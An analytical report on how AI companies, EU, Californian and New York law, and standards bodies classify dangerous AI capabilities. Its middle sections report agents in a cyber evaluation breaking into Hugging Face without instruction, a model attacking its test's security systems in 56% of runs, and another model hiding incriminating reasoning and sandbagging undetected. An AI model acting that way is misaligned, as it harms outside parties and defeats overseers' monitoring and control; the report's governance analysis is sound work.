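The companies have also changed their lists, which is relevant to a second disagreement, over whether developers who keep their own lists will update them as models improve.

| Danger and company | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion, OpenAI | Tracked in the first framework | No category from April 2025 |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons, OpenAI | Tracked in the first framework | Research Category from April 2025 |
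| Autonomy, OpenAI | One tracked category | Split in April 2025: self-improvement tracked, long-range autonomy and self-replication in research |
| Manipulation, Google DeepMind | Tested in 2024 as part of "persuasion and deception" | A category of its own in version 3.0, September 2025 |
| Cyber attacks, Anthropic | Named in version 2.2, with no exact threshold | Dropped in version 3.0, February 2026 |
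| Self-replication, Anthropic | Threshold | Checkpoint for further testing from October 2024 |

OpenAI removed persuasion because the risks did not meet its definition of severe harm, and because it thought many of them needed solutions from society as a whole, such as laws on labelling AI-generated content. It continued to ban political manipulation in its usage rules and to investigate influence operations.

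thezvi accepted that some persuasion risks need a response from society but denied that this excused OpenAI from tracking them. He particularly objected that persuasion had not even become a Research Category. That is a fair complaint, because persuasion seems a reasonable candidate for a group of dangers that OpenAI does not yet understand well. On the other hand, if OpenAI was confident that persuasion could not cause harm on the scale of its definition, more research into measuring it would not have changed the decision.

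Nuclear weapons lost their tracked status for a different reason. OpenAI expected nuclear risks to be substantially more severe than radiological ones, but said that it could not study them fully without access to classified information. It also pointed to physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material. A reader who saw only the shorter list could not tell that one danger had lost its tracked status because OpenAI considered the harm too small, and another because OpenAI could not study the harm properly.

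The split in the autonomy category was more of a refinement. OpenAI argued that a rapid speed-up in AI research was a different danger from a model acting alone for long periods or copying itself, and needed different tests. It kept the research speed-up as a tracked category because it had a plausible account of the harm, while its accounts of the other two dangers were not mature enough. At the same time, it dropped the labels "low" and "medium" from all its categories, since no decision had depended on them.

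OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both looked at persuasion early on, but within six months of each other in 2025, OpenAI dropped it and Google DeepMind made manipulation a category. Neither change followed from a result showing that models had become better or worse at persuading people. The two companies differed on what counts as severe harm. Pluralists expect this kind of disagreement, and more testing alone is unlikely to end it.

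The timing of Anthropic's change on cyber is harder to defend. It removed its unfinished entry in February 2026, two months before Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. A company may have good reasons to handle cyber attacks outside a policy on catastrophes, but readers who relied on the policy would have seen it stop covering the danger shortly before a model showed the capability.

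OpenAI's cyber category, by contrast, was still the right one when Astra arrived, but it lacked a finished standard for the level that Astra reached. A missing standard is easier to fix than a missing category, because the company at least knows what it has to measure. Still, the gap suggests that developers should write the standard for the top level well before a model gets there. Only about seven months separated the first model that OpenAI treated as High from the first that it designated Critical.

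### Where the Hugging Face incident fits

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were running ExploitGym, a cyber evaluation, for OpenAI, and nobody had asked them to attack an outside company. The model involved was unreleased, but it was not Astra.

The incident fits most obviously under cyber, since the agents exploited weaknesses in another organisation's computers. It also fits under "loss of control". The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025) uses that term for situations in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Oversight failed in this case and the consequences were unintended, though they were far from catastrophic.

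"Cyber" describes what the agents did, and "loss of control" describes how they came to do it. Filing the incident only under cyber would group it with attacks by criminals, and might lead a developer to concentrate on screening users. The loss-of-control label alone would hide that the agents needed strong hacking skills to get out.

OpenAI's own documents contain both ideas. The list of risk tiers in its *Frontier Governance Framework* has separate entries for cyber offence and loss of control. In the framework that governs its safeguards, several headings touch on the incident:

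- The cyber category mentions that a model with enough autonomy might get past sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers run untrusted software.
- Long-range autonomy, a Research Category, covers a model that carries out something like a cyber attack without a human directing it.
- Undermining safeguards, also a Research Category, covers both the ability and the tendency to get round restrictions.

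Self-replication would not fit, partly because OpenAI defines that category to exclude harm that relies on its tracked capabilities, such as hacking.

After the incident, OpenAI dealt with both causes under the cyber heading. For a model as capable as Astra, it now tries to prevent harm both from malicious users and from unauthorised actions by the model itself. The cyber heading makes sense for hacking, but it works less well for an agent that goes beyond its instructions without hacking anything. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the April 2025 version, had noted that cyber was the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI softens this a little in its table of Research Categories by suggesting a report on such safeguards for any model that reaches High or Critical in any tracked category.

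OpenAI later based a test on the incident, using the hardest ExploitGym tasks. Each model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its production safeguards off, tried to do so in 56% of runs, while Astra did not try in any.

Astra ranks as more dangerous than Sol on OpenAI's capability scale, but it behaved better in this test. A single cyber level cannot show both facts. A company that looked only at the level might put all its effort into containing Astra and run Sol with fewer checks, even though Sol repeatedly left its task.

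OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), as amended on 9 September, warns that Astra's lack of failures in such tests does not establish that it will be reliable in other settings. Astra is also harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected.

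The incident arguably belongs in neither category. OpenAI reserves its tracked categories for severe harm, and a break-in at one company falls far short of that. The framework sorts models by the worst they might do, so it has no category specifically for past events that did limited damage. Yet the incident changed how OpenAI trains its models more than most test results have. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says OpenAI learned not to rely on sandboxes alone to contain highly capable models. The company now believes it should train its most advanced models without live internet access, and it monitors every internal use in which a model has tools. These measures would also help against an agent that caused trouble without hacking anything.

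### "SI control incident"

On 16 October 2026 three US agencies introduced their own term for such events, "SI control incident" (the US government now calls AI "super intelligence"). NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices, centred on these incidents, for organisations that train or test advanced AI agents.

National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* gives the agencies' definition of an incident. One or more agents must take significant actions that nobody instructed them to take. Those actions must compromise policies (explicit or implicit), controls or security measures that the operator uses to limit the task or keep humans in charge. The agencies also define a "near-miss" as an event that did not become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

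The agencies contrast this with a cybersecurity incident, in which someone or something attacks a computer or the data on it. In a control incident the trouble starts with the AI itself. An event can be either, both or neither, as these invented cases show:

| Event | Cybersecurity incident | SI control incident |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a model's parameters | Yes | No |
| An agent abandons its task and breaks into another company | Yes | Yes |
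| An agent makes a payment that its operator never authorised | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Hidden text on a web page tricks an agent into sending out private files | Yes | No, because an attacker gave the instruction |
| An agent starts looking for a way out of its test environment, and a monitor stops it | Not necessarily | Probably a near-miss |

The Hugging Face break-in fits the second row, so these definitions remove the need to choose between two headings. The category also has no minimum level of damage, so it can cover events too small for a developer's safety framework. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at the security company Mitiga, mentions a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police. The tip is hard to classify under weapons, hacking or AI research, but it fits the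 agencies' category easily if nobody told the model to send it, since their examples include unauthorised messages to outsiders.

It will sometimes be hard to tell whether an action was "uninstructed". The same article describes incidents in which a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left Anthropic's test machines connected to the internet, although the models had been told that they were in an offline simulation. Suppose an operator who believes that all the machines an agent can reach are simulated tells it to break into every one, and one belongs to a real company. An investigator could call this a control incident, because the operator had implicitly limited the attack to simulated machines, or a mistake by the people who set up the test, because the agent did what it was told.

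Mitiga's executive objects instead that the definition excludes hijacked agents, however much damage they do, because the agencies treat an action as instructed even if an attacker planted the instruction. He also complains that the agencies wrote the practices for organisations that train or test agents, whereas the victims were doing neither. He says four leading developers disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. His own count is over 80. His company has an interest in selling protection to potential victims, but his complaint about the practices' intended audience is sound.

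Leaving out hijacked agents is easier to justify. If the aim is to measure how often agents depart from their instructions on their own, including cases where an attacker was in control would distort the figures. The distinction is less useful to a victim who needs to know whom to contact.

NIST may cover the excluded cases elsewhere. MeriTalk reports that the agency is considering splitting its general guidance on responding to incidents into one part for cybersecurity incidents involving AI and another for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. People at a NIST workshop in May, two months before the Hugging Face break-in, discussed the need for consistent terms for classifying incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

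An operator who sees an agent copying private files will often not know at first whether an attacker planted the instruction. The practices call for shutting down the activity and preserving the evidence, which makes sense either way, so the operator can wait to classify the incident until the investigation is over.

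## How governments wrote official categories into laws and codes

A company can remove a category from its own safety framework, as OpenAI did with persuasion, but laws can take that choice away. The European Union, California and New York have written definitions of serious AI risk into legal texts. These definitions differ so much that a model could count as a listed danger in Europe but fall outside both American laws.

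### The EU's definition of systemic risk

The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers must test these models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

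Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk has to meet three conditions:

- It is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
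- The impact can spread at scale from the model to the products that other companies build with it.

The second condition is very broad, since it covers rights and society as well as deaths and damage, and sets no minimum for any of them. The first is much narrower, because a danger that is just as great with weak models doesn't obviously qualify.

The Act leaves the detailed list to a code of practice, which under Article 56 is expected to identify the "type and nature" of systemic risks. Independent experts led the drafting, with support from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these rules. Hundreds of people from industry, universities and civil society commented. The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025) counts 40 measures in the final version of July 2025.

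Developers can choose whether to sign the Code, so its list is not strictly compulsory. The list is still official, because the European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that following the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the Act. A developer that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must show in some other way that it meets them.

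### Four risks that every signatory must assess

The part of the Code on dangerous models is the work of Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*. It has four "specified systemic risks", and signatories must include all four in their assessments:

| Specified risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Enabling attacks or accidents, for instance by making weapons much easier to produce or much more harmful |
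| Loss of control | People losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model |
| Cyber offence | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyber attacks, including attacks on critical systems |
| Harmful manipulation | Enabling the "strategic distortion" of what people believe or do, when the targets are large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions |

Most developers' own lists are shorter than the Code's. OpenAI probably included harmful manipulation and loss of control in its *Frontier Governance Framework* because of the Code, since neither is among its Tracked Categories. Anthropic's own policy has no cyber threshold, but the company would still need one to follow the Code.

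Automated AI research, a category in about half of the developers' frameworks, has no heading of its own in the Code. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities that could cause systemic risk, but its four specified risks mention models that create or improve AI systems by themselves only under loss of control. That heading fits a model that improves itself until nobody can restrain it, but it fits less well when an obedient model makes research dangerously fast, because people could still shut that model down.

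### Looking for risks that are not on the list

Signatories also have to search for other systemic risks. They first list candidates from the five areas of harm in the Act's definition: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include major accidents, discrimination, loss of privacy, environmental damage, concentration of power and child sexual abuse material. Signatories then analyse the nature and causes of each candidate and decide which ones are systemic risks from the model.

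Suppose banks across Europe use a model to screen loan applicants, and the model unfairly rejects people from one ethnic group. The developer should consider this risk, because the Code names non-discrimination as an example. But the developer might find that much weaker models discriminate just as badly and conclude that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities. It could then leave discrimination out of the rest of its assessment, though it could not leave out cyber offence.

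Even if the developer kept discrimination in, the rules for it would be looser. For the four specified risks, signatories must define measurable levels of risk, called tiers, in terms of what a model can do. For other risks, they can use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

The Code separates the causes of risk from the risks. It lists 14 capabilities, 10 propensities and 13 other sources of risk, such as a model's access to tools, the number of its users and the ease of removing its safeguards. An investigator of the Hugging Face break-in could use these lists to record strong hacking skills as a capability, acting against human intent as a propensity, and access to tools as a feature of the set-up. The record would show what a developer might change to prevent another break-in.

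### How the list changed between drafts

The drafters published three drafts before the final version. The table compares the first two with the final text:

| Subject | First draft | Second draft | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Required | Required | Required, with accidents added |
| Cyber attacks | Required | Required, for large-scale, sophisticated attacks | Required, for large-scale, sophisticated attacks |
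| Loss of control | Required | Required, as "loss of human oversight" | Required, as "loss of control" |
| Automated AI research | Required, with its own heading | Example under loss of human oversight | Possible cause of loss of control |
| Manipulation | Required, including loss of trust in the media | Required, if large-scale and harmful | Required, for large populations or high-stakes decision-makers |
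| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Required | Required, but only if unintentional | Example to draw on when looking for other risks |
| Child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | Open question | Additional risk to consider | Example to draw on when looking for other risks |

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) listed six required risks and let signatories add more. The drafters were still unsure how to choose the risks, and asked for suggestions about what makes a risk systemic, which risks to add and how to handle AI-generated sexual images.

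Hugging Face's *EU AI Act*, a set of comments on that draft, objected that so much work on these categories would leave fewer resources for risks better supported by recent evidence. It also warned that developers might handle those other risks badly if they looked only at the model and ignored its context. For example, the same model could be harmless in a writing tool but lead to discrimination in a system that screens job applicants. On the other side, the director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, later compared general-purpose models to car engines. Regulators set safety standards for engines as well as for cars, and a fault in one model can affect thousands of products. Testing the model is a sensible first step, but it can't show how every product built on it will behave.

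The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) combined automated research with loss of control, which left five required risks. It listed all others as "additional risks for consideration". The drafters said they wanted a clear starting point and enough flexibility to add risks as understanding improved. Their published criteria included the legal definition and whether a harm could spread quickly, set off other harms, be hard to reverse or result from the actions of a few people. They favoured risks that major international reports already recognised, that a developer could assess and that already had some tests.

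Because these practical criteria favour established tests, a list based on them will tend to leave out new dangers, and developers then have less reason to create tests for those dangers. OpenAI's requirement that a tracked danger be measurable has the same effect.

Some critics thought splitting the risks into two groups created a hierarchy with no basis in the Act, which puts fundamental rights alongside safety. They objected to treating serious harms to those rights as optional. The AI Office suggested that parts of the list might belong in its own guidelines, because every provider must follow the same legal meaning of "systemic risk", including those that don't sign the Code.

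In March 2025, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* moved discrimination from the required group of risks to the optional one. It also dropped the performance indicators that earlier drafts had proposed for checking compliance, such as the percentage of identified risks with an "unacceptable" tier. By then the drafters had received 354 submissions on the first draft and 336 on the second.

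The criteria in the second draft don't fully explain the decision on discrimination, since researchers could already test for it and few harms are more widely recognized internationally. The first condition in the Act's definition explains it better, because discrimination doesn't clearly get worse as models become more capable. But that is also a reason to doubt the definition, since a very capable model may spread an old kind of harm to far more people.

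The final version partly answered the critics. It kept only four required risks but replaced the optional group with the search for other systemic risks. Signatories therefore have to consider discrimination and explain how they identified the risks they kept, but they don't have to reach any particular conclusion about discrimination.

### The signatories' taskforce

The AI Office chairs a taskforce for companies that signed the Code, which is meant to help them apply it consistently. Harmful manipulation would be an obvious subject for the taskforce, because the Code doesn't define how many people count as a "large population" or how much influence counts as distortion.

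CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) describes the meeting of 17 July 2026 and mentions no discussion of manipulation. The AI Office explained how developers could monitor a model's use after its release. Monitoring could help with manipulation, because a test with volunteers may not reveal that someone is running thousands of fake accounts, but it won't determine what level of manipulation is unacceptable.

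The taskforce also discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which apply when a company considers making its models more capable because rivals may be releasing unsafe ones. The AI Office wants companies to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. This partly addresses the worry about "risk creep", although companies could also interpret "exceptional" differently.

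### Deaths and damage in California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Both laws define the worst harms by counting deaths, injuries and money, and both require a particular type of event:

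| | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York, as passed in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal term | "Catastrophic risk" | "Critical harm" |
| People killed or seriously injured | More than 50 | 100 or more |
| Or financial damage | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property | At least $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property" |
| Must come from one incident | Yes | Not stated |
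| Weapons | The model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon | Someone creates or uses a CBRN weapon |
| Acts without meaningful human involvement | A cyber attack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it | Conduct that would be a crime involving intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it |
| Escape from control | The model evades the control of its developer or user | No separate entry |

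SB 53 applies if there is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute materially to such an incident. It excludes harm from information already available elsewhere in much the same form, an exclusion similar to the marginal baselines in some developers' frameworks.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. Amendments in 2026 replaced "critical harm" with a definition of catastrophic risk modelled on California's, including its figures of 50 people and $1 billion, so the two states now have very similar lists. The amended act takes effect in January 2027. Every year, Californian officials must review how SB 53 defines the models and developers it covers, but the review does not include its definition of catastrophic risk.

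SB 53 excludes many events by type, however much damage they cause. It counts help with a weapon even if a person carries out the attack, but it counts a cyber attack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal gang used a model's advice to shut down a payment network and caused $3 billion in damage, the attack would probably fall outside the definition because the gang directed it, unless the model had also evaded someone's control. The EU Code would include the same danger under cyber offence, because it covers models that make attacks much easier for people to carry out.

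California's SB 53 counts only harm from a single incident, so it excludes harm that accumulates across many. A total of 1,000 separate frauds costing $5 million each would cause $5 billion in harm, but no single fraud would come near the law's $1 billion threshold. In proposing common minimum thresholds, Anterola and colleagues compared a year's worth of added cybercrime with that $1 billion figure, although the law applies it to one incident. Most of their estimated harm came from high-volume crime such as phishing, so a model could far exceed their reference figure without creating a catastrophic risk under SB 53.

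Neither state specifies a minimum probability for the harm. A developer that estimates a 1% chance of 60 deaths and one that estimates a 20% chance must each decide whether the risk is "material".

### A model that manipulates voters

Suppose a new model is extremely good at political manipulation. Before an election, a campaign could use it to send millions of voters false messages, each written to exploit the recipient's fears. The developer expects this to change how many people vote, but doesn't expect any deaths, injuries or property damage.

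Under the EU Code, this clearly counts as harmful manipulation, because the model would enable a campaign to distort the beliefs of a large population through deception and personal targeting. A signatory would have to write scenarios for this risk, test the model, estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, and compare the result with its risk tiers. If it judged the risk unacceptable, it could not release the model until it had reduced it.

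MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* objected that the second draft left providers a "significant margin" to decide when election manipulation was serious enough, and described handling the issue through a code of practice as risky. The final code defines manipulation more fully, but the objection still applies because providers also set the tiers.

The case falls outside SB 53 for two reasons. Nobody is killed or injured and no property is damaged, so it meets neither the casualty threshold nor the property-damage threshold. It also isn't a type of event the law covers, because people are directing the model as part of a campaign and it isn't helping to make a weapon. The original RAISE Act would have excluded the case for much the same reasons, and the amended version follows California's law.

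Changing the facts shows which part of the definition matters:

| What the developer foresees | EU Code | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A campaign uses the model to deceive millions of voters | Harmful manipulation | Outside | Outside |
| The same campaign causes a riot in which 60 people die or suffer serious injuries | Harmful manipulation | Outside, because people directed the model | Outside, because there are too few victims |
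| An agent escapes its operator's control, deceives the voters by itself and causes the same riot | Harmful manipulation and loss of control | Possibly a catastrophic risk | Outside, because there are too few victims |

In the last row, SB 53 would apply only if the model had materially contributed to the deaths and a court treated the messages and the riot as a single incident. A lawyer could argue that they were separate.

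A Californian developer could comply with SB 53 without testing for political manipulation. If it chose to include manipulation in its published framework, as Google DeepMind has done, it would arguably have to follow what it wrote. Companies therefore have a reason to be careful about adding categories that the law doesn't require.

Counting deaths and dollars, as the American laws do, is easier than judging "distortion" and keeps the state out of disputes about which political messages are acceptable. But winning an election by deceiving millions of people would be a severe harm by most standards, and the American laws would not cover it however many people were deceived. The EU list is better at making developers look for such harms, though it gives them little help in measuring them.

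### What the lists leave to evaluators

Companies that sign the Code can't choose which of the four risks to test for. They can't stop testing for manipulation because they consider it a problem for society to solve, as they could under their own frameworks. Evaluators must draw out a model's abilities at least as well as the likely attackers could, and look for signs that the model is hiding what it can do. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Signatories must normally bring in independent evaluators too, and signatories' reports to the AI Office must include at least five random samples of a model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

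The Code requires evaluations to be at least "state-of-the-art". It gives examples of methods, such as benchmarks, simulations and studies of how much a model helps people, but doesn't name specific tests. One company could measure cyber offence with The Last Ones and another with a set of software flaws, as long as each could defend its choice.

A company's choice of benchmarks can reduce its duties. A signatory may skip the independent evaluation for a given risk if its model is at least as safe as an earlier one that qualifies as a "safe reference model". To show this, the new model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't add materially to the risk, and there must be no other reason to expect more danger. If the company chose tests of isolated hacking skills, it might miss an improvement in the model's ability to carry out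 long attacks. The AI Office could challenge the choice, but only if it noticed the problem.

Signatories also decide how high to set each tier. They have to justify their tiers, leave a margin for error and include at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. Two companies could follow the same official list, get the same result from the savings experiment described earlier and still make opposite decisions about release, because one has set its unacceptable tier lower than the other.

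The drafters had tried to prevent this. The second draft called for tiers "on a fixed and comparable scale across Signatories" wherever possible, in line with international practice and any guidance from the AI Office. The final measure on tiers has no such requirement, so supporters of a common minimum lost a way to compare companies' thresholds directly. The change is easier to understand given the weak evidence available. Nobody has a well-tested scale for manipulation or loss of control, and a poor scale written into the Code could have been hard to replace.

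The American laws leave a similar gap. SB 53 specifies the number of deaths, but a developer still has to work out which test result would indicate a material risk of causing them. The developer's framework must explain how it defines and assesses its capability thresholds, which the law doesn't set.

The AI Office can narrow the differences in Europe by issuing guidance or by rejecting a company's reasons for a tier. The drafters described the Code as a possible bridge to harmonised European standards, which could eventually specify some of the tests and scales the Code leaves open.

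## How standards bodies choose a classification

Formal standards of the kind that may one day fill the gaps in the EU Code are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade also gives international standards a special status, so a list of AI capabilities in one could become official in many countries at once.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards together, through a subcommittee called SC 42. Its members are national standards bodies, and each country has one vote. Companies such as OpenAI have no vote, but they take part by persuading their national body or by supplying experts, who help with the drafting in a personal capacity.

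### From proposal to published standard

A country can join a committee as a participating member, which must vote and contribute to meetings, or as an observer, which may comment. The joint directives of ISO/IEC (2026) take a standard through six stages:

| Stage | What happens | What it takes to move on | Usual time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A national body or another authorised group proposes a project | Two-thirds of the participating members voting, and four or five members that promise experts | 12 weeks |
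| Preparatory | A working group of experts writes a draft | Consensus in the group | Not fixed |
| Committee | Members comment on the draft | Consensus, as judged by the committee's chair | 8 to 16 weeks for each draft |
| Enquiry | All national bodies may vote, including those outside the committee | Two-thirds of participating members in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | 12 weeks |
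| Approval | All national bodies vote on a final text, with no more technical changes | The same two majorities | 6 weeks |
| Publication | Staff correct errors and publish | No vote | 6 weeks |

A committee can skip the committee stage, and also the approval vote if the enquiry succeeds and the text needs no technical changes. Abstentions never count. A vote against a proposal counts only if the country gives a reason, and a vote against a later draft counts only if it comes with technical comments. A country that dislikes a category for political reasons would therefore need a technical objection for its vote against a later draft to count.

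ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned, reached by a process that tries to take everyone's views into account. It doesn't require unanimity. The committee's leaders decide which interests are important and whether opposition is sustained. They must try in good faith to resolve it, but if they fail, they can record it and proceed. Opponents can appeal. If the chair is unsure whether a revised draft has consensus, a two-thirds vote may settle the matter.

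This gives the chair and secretariat considerable influence over a contested list. Suppose 25 countries accept a list of AI dangers and three keep asking to add manipulation. The chair and secretariat could treat the three as an important interest and continue negotiating, or note the objection and send the list to a vote.

The head office cancels any project that doesn't reach the approval stage within 36 months, although a full standard can get one extension of up to a year.

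### An easier route for unsettled subjects

When a subject is still developing, or when members can't agree on a full standard in time, a committee can publish a technical specification instead. It can still contain requirements, but it skips the enquiry and needs approval from only two-thirds of the participating members who vote in the final eight-week ballot. Other countries have no vote, and there is no separate limit on the share of votes against.

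The difference matters more than it might seem. In these invented ballots, 30 participating members vote:

| Participating members | Other national bodies | Full standard | Technical specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 for, 9 against | None vote | Fails, with 30% of all votes against | Passes |
| 21 for, 9 against | 10 for | Passes, with 22.5% against | Passes |
| 24 for, 6 against | 2 for, 8 against | Fails, with 35% against | Passes |

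In the last row, countries that did none of the drafting block a full standard that 80% of the participants wanted, though they could not block a technical specification.

Two technical specifications may also compete, as long as neither conflicts with an existing international standard. SC 42 could in principle publish one that classifies AI capabilities by subject and another that classifies them by who acts. That would suit pluralists and let users try both before the committee turned one into a full standard, which takes another two-thirds vote. But a regulator that wanted a single official list would still have to choose between them.

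### ISO/IEC 42119-8

Singapore has championed ISO/IEC 42119-8, a project on testing generative AI. In *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), IMDA and Enterprise Singapore, the two government agencies behind it, call it the first international standard of its kind. This slightly overstates its status, because the project is for a technical specification. The project was already under way when they announced it in April 2026. ISS's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, a Serbian catalogue entry, records that the proposal ballot closed on 10 June 2025, and DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a German one, dates the start of the work to 12 September.

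The project covers "prompt-based text-to-text" systems, which take written instructions and produce written answers. BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, which reproduces the proposal, says that current methods for assessing quality and safety are fragmented, so results are hard to compare. The specification is meant to cover red-teaming and its relation to benchmarks, the analysis of results, and documentation. It limits red-teaming to attacks through a system's prompts, which excludes techniques such as data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with a model's training data.

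The proposal would standardise methods and has no list of capabilities or dangers. It mentions hallucination, toxicity, misinformation, bias and leaks of sensitive data, but only to explain why testing is needed. It also excludes "specific quantitative technical details", such as a minimum number of prompts. However, the standard would set out "key concerns to be addressed in terms of coverage", which the drafters could turn into a list of subjects that every evaluator has to test. The working group would then have to settle the argument over categories.

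The specification's scope leaves out much of the evidence on dangerous capabilities. It would cover a set of written chemistry questions but not The Last Ones, because that test requires the model to operate tools and move through a network. Two evaluators could follow the finished specification and still have no common rules for the test behind the proposed cyber threshold.

ISO listed the project in June 2026 at stage 20.00, the beginning of the preparatory stage, and noted that a working group had prepared a draft. DIN still listed it as an approved work item in July. Neither recorded a ballot on the text, so it is probably still a draft in December 2026. The next step is likely to resemble the vote on a companion document, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025), which was open to members from 9 June to 4 August 2025. If the 36 months run from September 2025,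 Singapore's project has until about September 2028 to reach its own ballot.

### Europe's late standards and China's long list

European standards have more legal force. Once the European Commission has cited a "harmonised" standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The Commission asked two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards for the AI Act, and their joint AI committee, JTC 21, is writing them.

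The request, known as M/593 and later amended by M/613, covers ten subjects: risk management, data, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and the procedures for checking compliance. It concerns "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The Act already lists which uses are high-risk, so the committee doesn't choose them and only works out the methods.

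Neither M/593 nor its amendment covers general-purpose models. The Act also provides for standards on these models, but for now the Code of Practice is used in their place. JTC 21 therefore has no mandate under this request to define "harmful manipulation" or to decide how strong a model's cyber abilities must be to count as dangerous.

The committee fell behind, so in October 2025 its parent bodies, CEN and CENELEC, stepped in to get the main standards ready by the end of 2026. Even this faster timetable would have missed August 2026, when the high-risk rules were then due to start applying. CEN and CENELEC asked for a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, which would then go to the working groups for information and final comments. They also agreed that a standard could skip the formal vote if its public enquiry succeeded.

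They describe these steps as exceptional and temporary, and point out that the enquiry stays open to all members and stakeholders. That openness has limited effect if a standard skips the formal vote, because the committee will then deal with comments from the enquiry only in the next version. A consumer group that spots a serious omission during the enquiry could see the standard published without a fix. But a standard that arrives years late doesn't protect consumers either. CEN and CENELEC say JTC 21 has had wider participation than any earlier European work on AI standards, and that may be one reason it is slow.

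China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has been more willing to fix categories. Its AI Safety Governance Framework, first published in 2024 and revised in September 2025, sorts risks by where they arise: in the technology itself, in its use, or in its wider effects on society. The revised version includes loss of control and the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and it grades risks by a system's setting, capability and scale of use. The framework is guidance. A 2024 TC260 document on generative AI services is much more specific. It lists 31 risks under five headings, ranging from violations of "core socialist values" to discrimination and infringement of other people's rights, and calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. TC260 thus settled both questions that the proposal for 42119-8 leaves open. The document's political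 content also shows why countries might not want to adopt another country's detailed list, even if it is easy to apply.

### Hazards chosen for a chat assistant

Benchmark makers need categories before they can write any questions, so they can't wait for a vote. MLCommons, a non-profit consortium that develops AI benchmarks, published a trial version of its safety test in April 2024. A working group with members from companies, universities and civil society started from one situation, an adult chatting in English with a general-purpose assistant. It considered typical, malicious and vulnerable users and drew up 13 categories of hazard, but had tests ready for only seven.

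The full benchmark, AILuminate, followed in December 2024 with 12 categories, all of them tested:

| Group | Hazards |
|---|---|
| Physical | Violent crimes; sex-related crimes; child sexual exploitation; suicide and self-harm; indiscriminate weapons |
| Non-physical | Non-violent crimes; hate; defamation; privacy; intellectual property |
| Contextual | Specialised advice; sexual content |

The category that disappeared was elections, which had covered false information about how voting works.

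The starting point explains most of the list. The list has a category for self-harm because some users are vulnerable, and it leaves out automated AI research because that is unlikely to hurt anyone chatting with an assistant. The "contextual" group exists because medical advice or sexual content may be acceptable in one product and not in another.

AILuminate measures sensible things for a company choosing a chatbot, but its list of categories would make a poor safety framework. Hacking falls under non-violent crimes, along with fraud and theft, so the ability to attack a power grid would have no separate category. The benchmark also measures how often a system gives unacceptable answers, which reflects its safeguards and tendencies more than its maximum capability.

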